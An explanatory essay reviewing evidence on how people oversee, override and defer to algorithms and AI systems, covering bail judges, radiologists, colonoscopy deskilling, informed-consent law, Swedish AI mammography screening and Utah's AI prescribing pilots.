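Even if the hospital has good evidence that its system reads scans more accurately than its doctors, it has to decide what happens when a doctor disagrees with the system. In theory, her overrides improve accuracy only if she can pick out the scans the system has misread. Researchers in courts, clinics and laboratories have tested whether people can do this. They have also begun to ask whether relying on accurate systems makes people worse at making the same decisions themselves, which could happen even if every decision turned out well.

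### Formulas against experts

Meehl, the psychologist who imagined the professor's broken leg, compared experts with simple statistical formulas in a 1954 book. He found about 20 studies in which both had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies from psychology and medicine and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

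Most of this research compared people's accuracy with that of formulas. It provides little evidence about how well people decide when they can see the formula's answer, which is how most courts and hospitals use such systems.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large city on the east coast of the United States, who decide whether to release people between arrest and trial. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations: 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

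It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, and the researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They could then estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge did, so that a judge who simply preferred to release more people wouldn't look like a bad predictor.

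The judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm's choices. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, though the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent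 offence while on release.

About six of the court's 62 judges improve on the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably. This makes it hard for the court to let only the better judges override the algorithm.

These results may not carry over to the hospital. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the system lacked. A doctor who examines a patient has a much better chance. The judges also had a single legal goal. When people have several goals, an override that looks like a mistake when judged by one goal may serve another.

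A recommendation can influence a judge even when it contains no new information about risk. McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides?* how judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when the state added recommendations to its risk predictions without changing the predictions. Angelova and her colleagues found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detention. Whoever chooses that score is deciding how much risk the public should accept, which accuracy alone can't settle.

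### Radiologists and a better reader

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the hospital's situation. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw only the X-ray for some readings, and for others also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

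By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists moved towards the AI's more accurate predictions without becoming more accurate themselves, because losses on some patients cancelled gains on others. The predictions helped when they rated a condition very unlikely, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

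Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's multiplier) + *d* × log(own odds).

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds of illness before she sees the prediction, and the multiplier is how much the prediction should change them. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the multiplier reflects only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

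Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who makes only the first mistake, underweighting the AI, still makes better decisions with it than without it, because her beliefs move in the right direction, though not far enough. The second mistake can make her decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Suppose the hospital's doctor notices a faint shadow, allows for it, and puts the odds of illness at 1 to 18. The system has picked up the same shadow. Its prediction would normally multiply the odds by nine, but suppose that, because she has already counted the shadow, it should only double them, to 1 to 9. If she treats the prediction as entirely new evidence, she will multiply her odds by nine, to 1 to 2. Even if she is sceptical and only triples them, she ends up at 1 to 6, still too high, and may order a biopsy the patient doesn't need.

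Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so their knowledge had value. But given how the radiologists actually combined the sources, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. However, the radiologists had only brief training with this AI, and people who used it for years might learn how its readings overlap with their own.

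### A hundred experiments

The radiologists' result is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

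The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate both times:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People using AI |
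|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews were bad at both, so they rejected good advice too often. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the bail judges, most of whom chose badly when to override. If it's right, people become less useful as the final check on a system as it becomes more accurate than they are.

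In more than 95% of these human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so we can conclude little from the result about other ways of working together. The result also comes mostly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In about a tenth of the results, people created something, such as a text or an image. The combination did slightly better on these tasks than the person or the AI alone, though that gain could have been due to chance. The experiments varied widely, and the AI systems in them are now old. Newer systems are likely to beat people at more tasks, which would make the hotel-review pattern more common.

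People can still improve on AI when someone else combines the answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. The researchers pooled answers that people and models had reached separately, so nobody had to decide how much weight to give the AI, as each radiologist did in the X-ray experiment.

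### Keeping the final say

The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In a later study by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

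This suggests that the hospital could compromise by letting its doctor change the system's measurement of a tumour by up to 2 mm. She couldn't do much harm, and she would be less likely to reject the system altogether. But the same limit would stop her from correcting a large error in a broken-leg case. It may therefore make people feel in control without giving them control in the cases where they most need it.

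People also care about how much of a decision they hand over. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers, whose replies to everyday dilemmas matched each person's values in different ways. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the person's own values but recommended the option that those values seemed to count against. The researchers then described new tasks. People rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about which one to consult, but in 38% of choices about which one could act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, so people might behave differently with real ones. Refusing to let a program act also protects only a person's formal right to decide, since she may still do whatever it advises.

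Many laws and guidelines require a person to oversee an automated system and to be able to override it. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, reviewed 41 such policies in a 2022 paper. He argued that people mostly can't do what these rules expect of them. The rules therefore, in his view, make faulty systems look safe and shift blame from the institutions that adopt the systems to the workers who operate them. He proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm, and then show evidence that its form of oversight works.

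The bail study supports Green's main claim, since the judges' oversight increased the harm it was supposed to prevent. A hospital that tells patients "a doctor checks every result" should find out whether the checks catch more errors than they introduce. But there are other reasons to keep a person involved. A patient may also want somebody to hear and answer her objection, and a doctor could do that even if overriding the system never improved accuracy.

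AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the overseer's job harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers are expected to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this. They also argue that overseeing automation gradually makes people less able to oversee it, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators get less practice as the system does more, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

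### Requiring a loss and causing one

Deferring to a system doesn't require the hospital's doctor to give up her judgement, because she can still read every scan herself before following it. But most people who follow a better system could still stop using their own judgement in practice. Similarly, owning a car doesn't require anyone to become unfit, but people who drive everywhere walk less.

A person who works with a more accurate system might stop using her own judgement but still be able to decide well without the system, or she might lose that ability. The first loss ends as soon as she starts thinking for herself again, but the second would take retraining to repair, so it is a greater threat to her power to take decisions back from the system.

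### Judgement that people don't use

Shaw and Nave, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied the first kind of loss in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without checking it, instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", in which a person uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking about the problem.

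In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. In puzzles like these, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

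People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Their confidence averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

The 80% figure overstates how much thinking the chatbot replaced, because its wrong answers were ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A better measure is the drop in accuracy. If the people who consulted the chatbot were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy from about 46% to about 19%. That means it misled them on roughly 27 puzzles in every 100, which is still a large effect.

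In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about a third as often as participants usually did. This should concern hospitals that buy a system to save time, because doctors in a hurry may be the least likely to notice its mistakes. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

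Many people in these experiments failed to notice errors that they could have found with a minute's thought. But the experiments don't show that people were foolish to defer. The chatbot was right about half the time, only slightly more often than they were, and access to it still raised their overall accuracy to about 51%. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender can be the best policy when a system is reliably better than its user. The experiments also can't show whether anyone lost the ability to solve puzzles, because each person took part only once and wasn't retested later without the chatbot.

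### Skill that people may lose

There is much less evidence about lost ability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that had measured it directly. In that 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors had done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

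The 19 experienced doctors did 1,443 of these unassisted colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, and appears to be what Bengio and colleagues cited as a 6% drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

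The study's obvious weakness is that it did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The doctors may have seen healthier patients in the later months, or used the AI on the patients who seemed most likely to have growths. The figures also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention because they had come to expect the system to alert them. If attention was the problem, it might return within days of switching the system off.

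Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed doctors learning to do colonoscopies and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. The study included only six doctors, so it proves little. But both results could be true, because a beginner might learn from seeing the system point out a growth she missed, while an expert who would have found it anyway might only learn to look less carefully.

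Even if AI does weaken doctors' skill, patients may gain overall. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a 2025 Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a hospital's detection rate rises by 12.5 percentage points when it uses the system and falls by six when it doesn't. The hospital would then find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the system for at least a third of them. However, the two figures come from different countries, and the gain may be smaller in ordinary use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a 2026 paper on a Norwegian trial, notes that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the gain.

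This calculation also leaves out why doctors need to be able to find growths unaided. If they no longer can, their hospital has no backup when the software fails, and fewer people who could tell that an update had made the system worse. Three months of data can't show how far skill would fall over ten years, or what would happen to doctors who had never worked without AI.

### Reasons on display

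Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the final answer, and some systems now show it to users. Generating this text tends to make the answers more accurate, but it may not describe how the model reached them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that showing it invites deference in two stages. First, the text resembles a person's careful thinking, so users come to see the model as something that could think for them. They then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do.

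The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own, and it does not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. It cites research suggesting that an explanation can make people trust a system even when the explanation is random. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together, but their experiments ended in mid-2023, before most models displayed reasoning of this kind.

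The paper concludes by advising against asking models for reasons at all. That seems too strong, because a doctor who gets only the system's answer has nothing to check. She would do better to treat the displayed steps as claims to check, not as evidence of how the system works.

### Testing the remedies

A common proposal is for people to commit to an answer before they see the system's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The X-ray experiment partly tested this proposal. One group of 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI, recorded their answers, and then read the same X-rays again with its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues pooled this group with 33 radiologists who had read each patient's X-rays with and without AI, weeks apart. In the combined group, the predictions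 still made the radiologists worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Committing first ensures that doctors form their own judgement, but they still have to learn how to combine it with the system's.

Combining feedback with payment has worked better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and because the same people received both the money and the feedback, it's unclear which helped. Hospitals would also find it hard to give immediate feedback, because they learn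 the right answer only for some patients, often weeks later.

Public pressure seems to help less. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) looked at bail judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves from blame, since voters are more likely to hear about a crime by someone a judge released than about a harmless person a judge detained.

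The more promising remedies change who does what. If the hospital followed Agarwal and colleagues' advice, the system would handle the scans on which it was confident, and doctors would read most of the others without its help. The doctors would keep practising, but they would see few easy scans and might lose their sense of what a healthy patient's scan looks like. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI each had a fixed part of the task. Together they did slightly better than either could alone, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

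Alternatively, the hospital could have the doctor and the system read every scan separately and combine their answers with a formula. This would use her knowledge without relying on her to decide when to override the system, and she would have a reason to read carefully because her reading would affect the result. However, she would lose the final say on the diagnosis, which would matter to a doctor who wants to preserve her standing. The hospital would also still need a way for her to report a broken-leg case that the formula couldn't handle.

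A hospital worried mainly about skill could require doctors to work without the system from time to time. This may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. Practice without AI may need to be frequent, or to come with feedback on what the doctor missed. It would also leave some adenomas undetected. If Danish doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, the trial's figures imply that about one in 80 of all their patients would be told no adenoma was found when the doctor would have found one with AI. Those patients would be worse off for the sake of a skill that mostly benefits other people, so the hospital ought at least to tell them.

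## How do patients defer to doctors without giving up the right to decide?

People relied on experts long before AI. A patient with chest pain usually can't check her doctor's diagnosis, so she accepts it. Doctors make serious mistakes, and until the 1970s many also decided how much their patients should know. Patients still defer to doctors about what is wrong with them, but they now have much firmer control over their treatment.

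### How often doctors are wrong

Diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States, according to the best current estimate, from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery, Schaffer and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with three groups of dangerous diseases, which cause about 6.0 million vascular events (such as strokes), 6.2 million infections and 1.5 million cancers a year. Using error rates from earlier studies, they estimated that doctors misdiagnose 11.1% of these cases and that 4.4% of all these patients, or about 600,000, suffer serious harm as a result. That is roughly three-quarters of the total, and the researchers extrapolated to all other diseases to get the rest. Under more cautious assumptions, their total fell to 549,000.

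The average covers large differences between diseases. In *Burden of Harm from Diagnostic Error Still High*, Newman-Toker says that doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes. A patient therefore has much better reason to trust a hospital to catch a heart attack than to catch a stroke. These rates cover only people who had the disease, so they don't show how often doctors diagnose it in people who don't have it.

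Applied Radiology's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact From Diagnostic Errors* notes that earlier estimates of serious harm ranged from 40,000 to 4 million people a year. Some researchers counted only deaths in hospital, while others included lasting disability or patients treated elsewhere. Emergency doctors strongly disputed a related government report, which attributed 250,000 deaths a year to misdiagnosis in emergency departments. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) objected that the report's error rate came from three small studies totalling 1,758 patients. Critics also said the report extrapolated its rate of harm from a single death in Canada, according to Freeman in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. The report used malpractice claims to work out which diseases doctors miss most, but ACEP Now argued that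 such claims can't show this.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading patients' records. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in the care of 52 of 347 hospital patients, or 15%, and major harm in five. But reviewers who know how a case ended may overestimate how obvious the right diagnosis was. The 795,000 figure is therefore rough, though even half that number would make misdiagnosis a major cause of death and disability.

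It is still reasonable to believe doctors. A patient who stopped trusting them because they miss one stroke in six would have to rely on her own diagnosis, which would usually be worse. But she has good reason to want some protection against their mistakes.

### What doctors used to keep from patients

Medical paternalism is the practice of deciding for patients, for their own good, without their agreement. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of whom preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a 1979 survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues, 97% of 264 doctors at a university hospital in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell them. Each survey covered only one hospital and recorded what doctors said they did, but the choice of hospital can't explain so large a difference.

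Many of the doctors in 1961 feared that the truth would destroy a patient's hope. Most said they had learned their policy from experience, but Oken concluded that it came mainly from their own feelings about cancer. A doctor who never tells patients the truth can't find out how well they would cope with it, just as a hospital that biopsies only patients with flagged scans can't find out how many cancers it misses.

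A cancer patient in 1961 had the legal right to refuse an operation. But if her surgeon had told her that she had an ulcer instead of cancer, he had withheld the knowledge she needed to use that right.

Courts gradually required doctors to share that knowledge. In 1959 a 19-year-old, Jerry Canterbury, had back surgery in Washington, DC. His surgeon, William Spence, didn't mention that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The day after it, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. (Canterbury still lost, because a jury later sided with the surgeon.)

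Many American courts had previously judged doctors only by what their profession customarily disclosed. By that standard, the doctors in Oken's survey who kept quiet would have done nothing wrong, since nine in ten did the same. Under the new rule, doctors could no longer justify withholding information on the grounds that other doctors withheld it too.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, so there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because serious harm to the baby was unlikely. The obstetrician also thought that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The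 court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of significant risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk counts as significant if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

### Who decides what

These cases established the modern form of informed consent, in which a doctor explains a treatment and its alternatives and the patient decides whether to have it. The obstetrician's training made her an authority on how likely the baby's shoulders were to get stuck, but not on how much Montgomery should mind that risk compared with the risks of surgery. This division fits Raz's view that, on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than getting the best result.

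A patient can therefore believe everything her doctor says and still refuse his advice. English law protects even refusals that seem very dangerous. In a 1994 case, a man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without a below-the-knee amputation, but he refused the operation. Less drastic treatment dealt with the immediate danger, but the hospital would not promise to leave the leg alone in future. A judge found that he understood the choice well enough to make it, and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent.

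The right to refuse would be of limited use if patients couldn't tell good doctors from bad ones. Licensing helps by keeping untrained people out of the profession, so a patient doesn't have to test her surgeon's knowledge herself. She can also get a second opinion, and if the two doctors disagree, she learns that the question is less certain than it seemed. If a doctor's carelessness injures her, she can sue, which gives doctors a reason to be careful and makes them answer for what they did.

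Doctors still influence patients' decisions more than this division suggests. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor needn't mention a treatment she considers unreasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would agree with her. Patients can't choose a treatment that nobody mentions to them. Doctors can also influence decisions by how they word the facts. Barbara McNeil and colleagues found in 1982 that people were more likely to choose surgery for lung cancer when told that 90% of patients survive the operation than when told that 10% die.

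### When patients can't decide

An unconscious patient can't consent, so doctors may give him the treatment he urgently needs. He can make his own decisions again when he wakes up, though he can't reverse what the doctors have already done. Other patients lose the ability to decide for much longer. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act* requires whoever decides for them to act in their best interests and consider their wishes, feelings and values. People can also refuse particular treatments in advance or choose someone to decide for them if they lose the ability to do so.

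The courts in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* also let doctors withhold information that would seriously harm a patient. If doctors could use this exception whenever they thought a patient might make a bad choice, they could return to the practices of 1961. Both courts therefore warned against using it to stop patients from refusing treatment.

A more common problem is that many conscious, capable patients don't understand what they have agreed to. In 2012 Jane Weeks and colleagues reported on nearly 1,200 Americans who had received chemotherapy for advanced lung or bowel cancer. The treatment might prolong their lives, but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer did not report understanding that it was very unlikely to cure them. Some may never have heard this clearly, and others may have been unable to accept it. They had the right to decide, but may have chosen months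 of unpleasant treatment in the false hope of a cure.

Other patients understand the choice but delegate it to the doctor. They keep the right to decide as long as they can change their minds.

### When the better diagnostician is a machine

If an AI system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, a patient has no new reason to give up her right to decide, because she already relied on someone else for the facts. The change matters more to her doctor, who used to be the authority on those facts.

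In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that American malpractice law could force doctors to follow an AI system that diagnoses more accurately than they do. Doctors are negligent if their care falls below the standard the law expects, which rises as better methods become available. Once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, a doctor who doesn't use it will fall below the standard, and so will a hospital that relies on doctors instead. A doctor who uses the system but overrides it also takes a large legal risk, because if she is wrong, the patient's lawyer will ask why she rejected a source that is right much more often than she is.

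The pendant example shows how this could harm patients. The hospital's doctor was right in 18 of the 20 cases in which she knew something decisive that the system didn't. If she overrides the system in all 20, she makes two mistakes, and a patient could blame her alone for each. If she follows it in all 20, patients get 18 wrong diagnoses, but each time she can say that she relied on the better source. A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore follow the system in all 20 cases.

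Courts need not treat every override alike. A court might well accept that seeing a pendant gave a doctor good reason to override the system, even if it would not accept a hunch. When a doctor is less accurate than the system, most overrides based on hunches make decisions worse, so fear of a lawsuit could also prevent some bad overrides. But doctors may not know in advance which reasons a court will accept, and may follow the system to be safe.

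Froomkin and colleagues also foresee hospitals needing fewer specialists, and so fewer doctors training in those fields. But developers need human experts to produce much of the data that new systems learn from, especially when a new kind of scanner arrives. Medicine could end up with what Froomkin and colleagues call a "diagnostic monoculture", in which everyone in a specialty depends on the same mechanised approach.

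It would then be hard to discover that the approach was wrong. Suppose every hospital's system mistakes one rare disease for a common one, and doctors treat every patient for the common one. The records will contain nobody with the rare disease who was diagnosed correctly, so they can't show that such patients do better. The problem would be worse if a second system chose the treatments, because patients with the same symptoms would all get the same treatment, and nobody would learn whether another worked better.

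Froomkin and colleagues conclude that the law should require doctors to participate meaningfully in diagnosis. They admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the doctors and the machines. It could also make diagnoses less accurate for today's patients, since people who can override a more accurate system often do so in the wrong cases. In return, doctors could still detect mistakes in future. They also consider having a control group, or taxing the machines to pay for a corps of expert radiologists. A control group might be cheaper, because doctors would need to diagnose only a sample of patients independently. Changing the law might not be enough, because hospitals could still replace doctors with machines to save money.

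### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more modest arrangement, in which an AI system decided how many radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. In early results, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

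*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, including interval cancers, cancers that screening missed but that were found within about two years.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
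| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer describes the AI as reducing interval cancers by 12%, but that is stronger than the evidence allows. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The trial did achieve its main aim, which was to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. Since the radiologists also had much less to read, that is a good result.

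Radiologists working with the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed over the next two years. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have become noticeable in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women went through treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds should help show how many of each there were. Until then, women who know these figures could reasonably disagree about whether they want the more sensitive test.

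The trial involved one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every mammogram. But it could start to raise the legal standard, as Froomkin and colleagues predicted. If a hospital keeps the older method and misses a woman's cancer, her lawyer could ask why it didn't use a method that found a larger share of cancers. England launched another trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

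### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI issue prescriptions. On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot for adults with mild or moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions, and the system chooses from a fixed list of treatments that they apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how doctors' supervision will loosen in stages:

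| Patients | What a doctor does | What happens to a mistake the doctor spots |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | The patient never receives the prescription |
| About 500 more | Reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them | The patient may already have started treatment |
| Everyone after that | Reviews a weekly sample | As above, but nobody may notice a mistake outside the sample |

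The doctor decides each case at first, but eventually just checks how well the system works overall. This change seems reasonable for acne creams, because they rarely do serious harm and patients can stop using them. It would be much harder to justify for surgery.

The first stage is too small to establish that the system is safe. If doctors found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Nolla Health also cites evidence from real cases, in which it says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because a mistake that the system and the clinician share counts as a success. A correct recommendation that the clinician wrongly rejects counts as a failure, so a system that was much better than doctors would never score 100%.

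In a separate pilot, run by the company Doctronic, an AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctors still had to approve every renewal when Fierce Healthcare published *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time. One of the founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would please patients, but any change to the system makes its earlier safety record a weaker guide to how safe it is now.

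Doctronic's pilot also led to a dispute over who should decide how far to trust the system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused, because a doctor was still checking every renewal. They said that the board's role was advisory and that the AI office could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. The state had therefore delegated the decisions but kept the power to take them back. After about three months, a status report by the AI office recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence that patients had benefited.

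Utah has set aside a protection that patients normally have. People need a state licence to practise medicine there, but the state can suspend such rules for a trial, as KSL notes in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that by allowing Doctronic's pilot, Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Federal law may be an obstacle to the pilot, though the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

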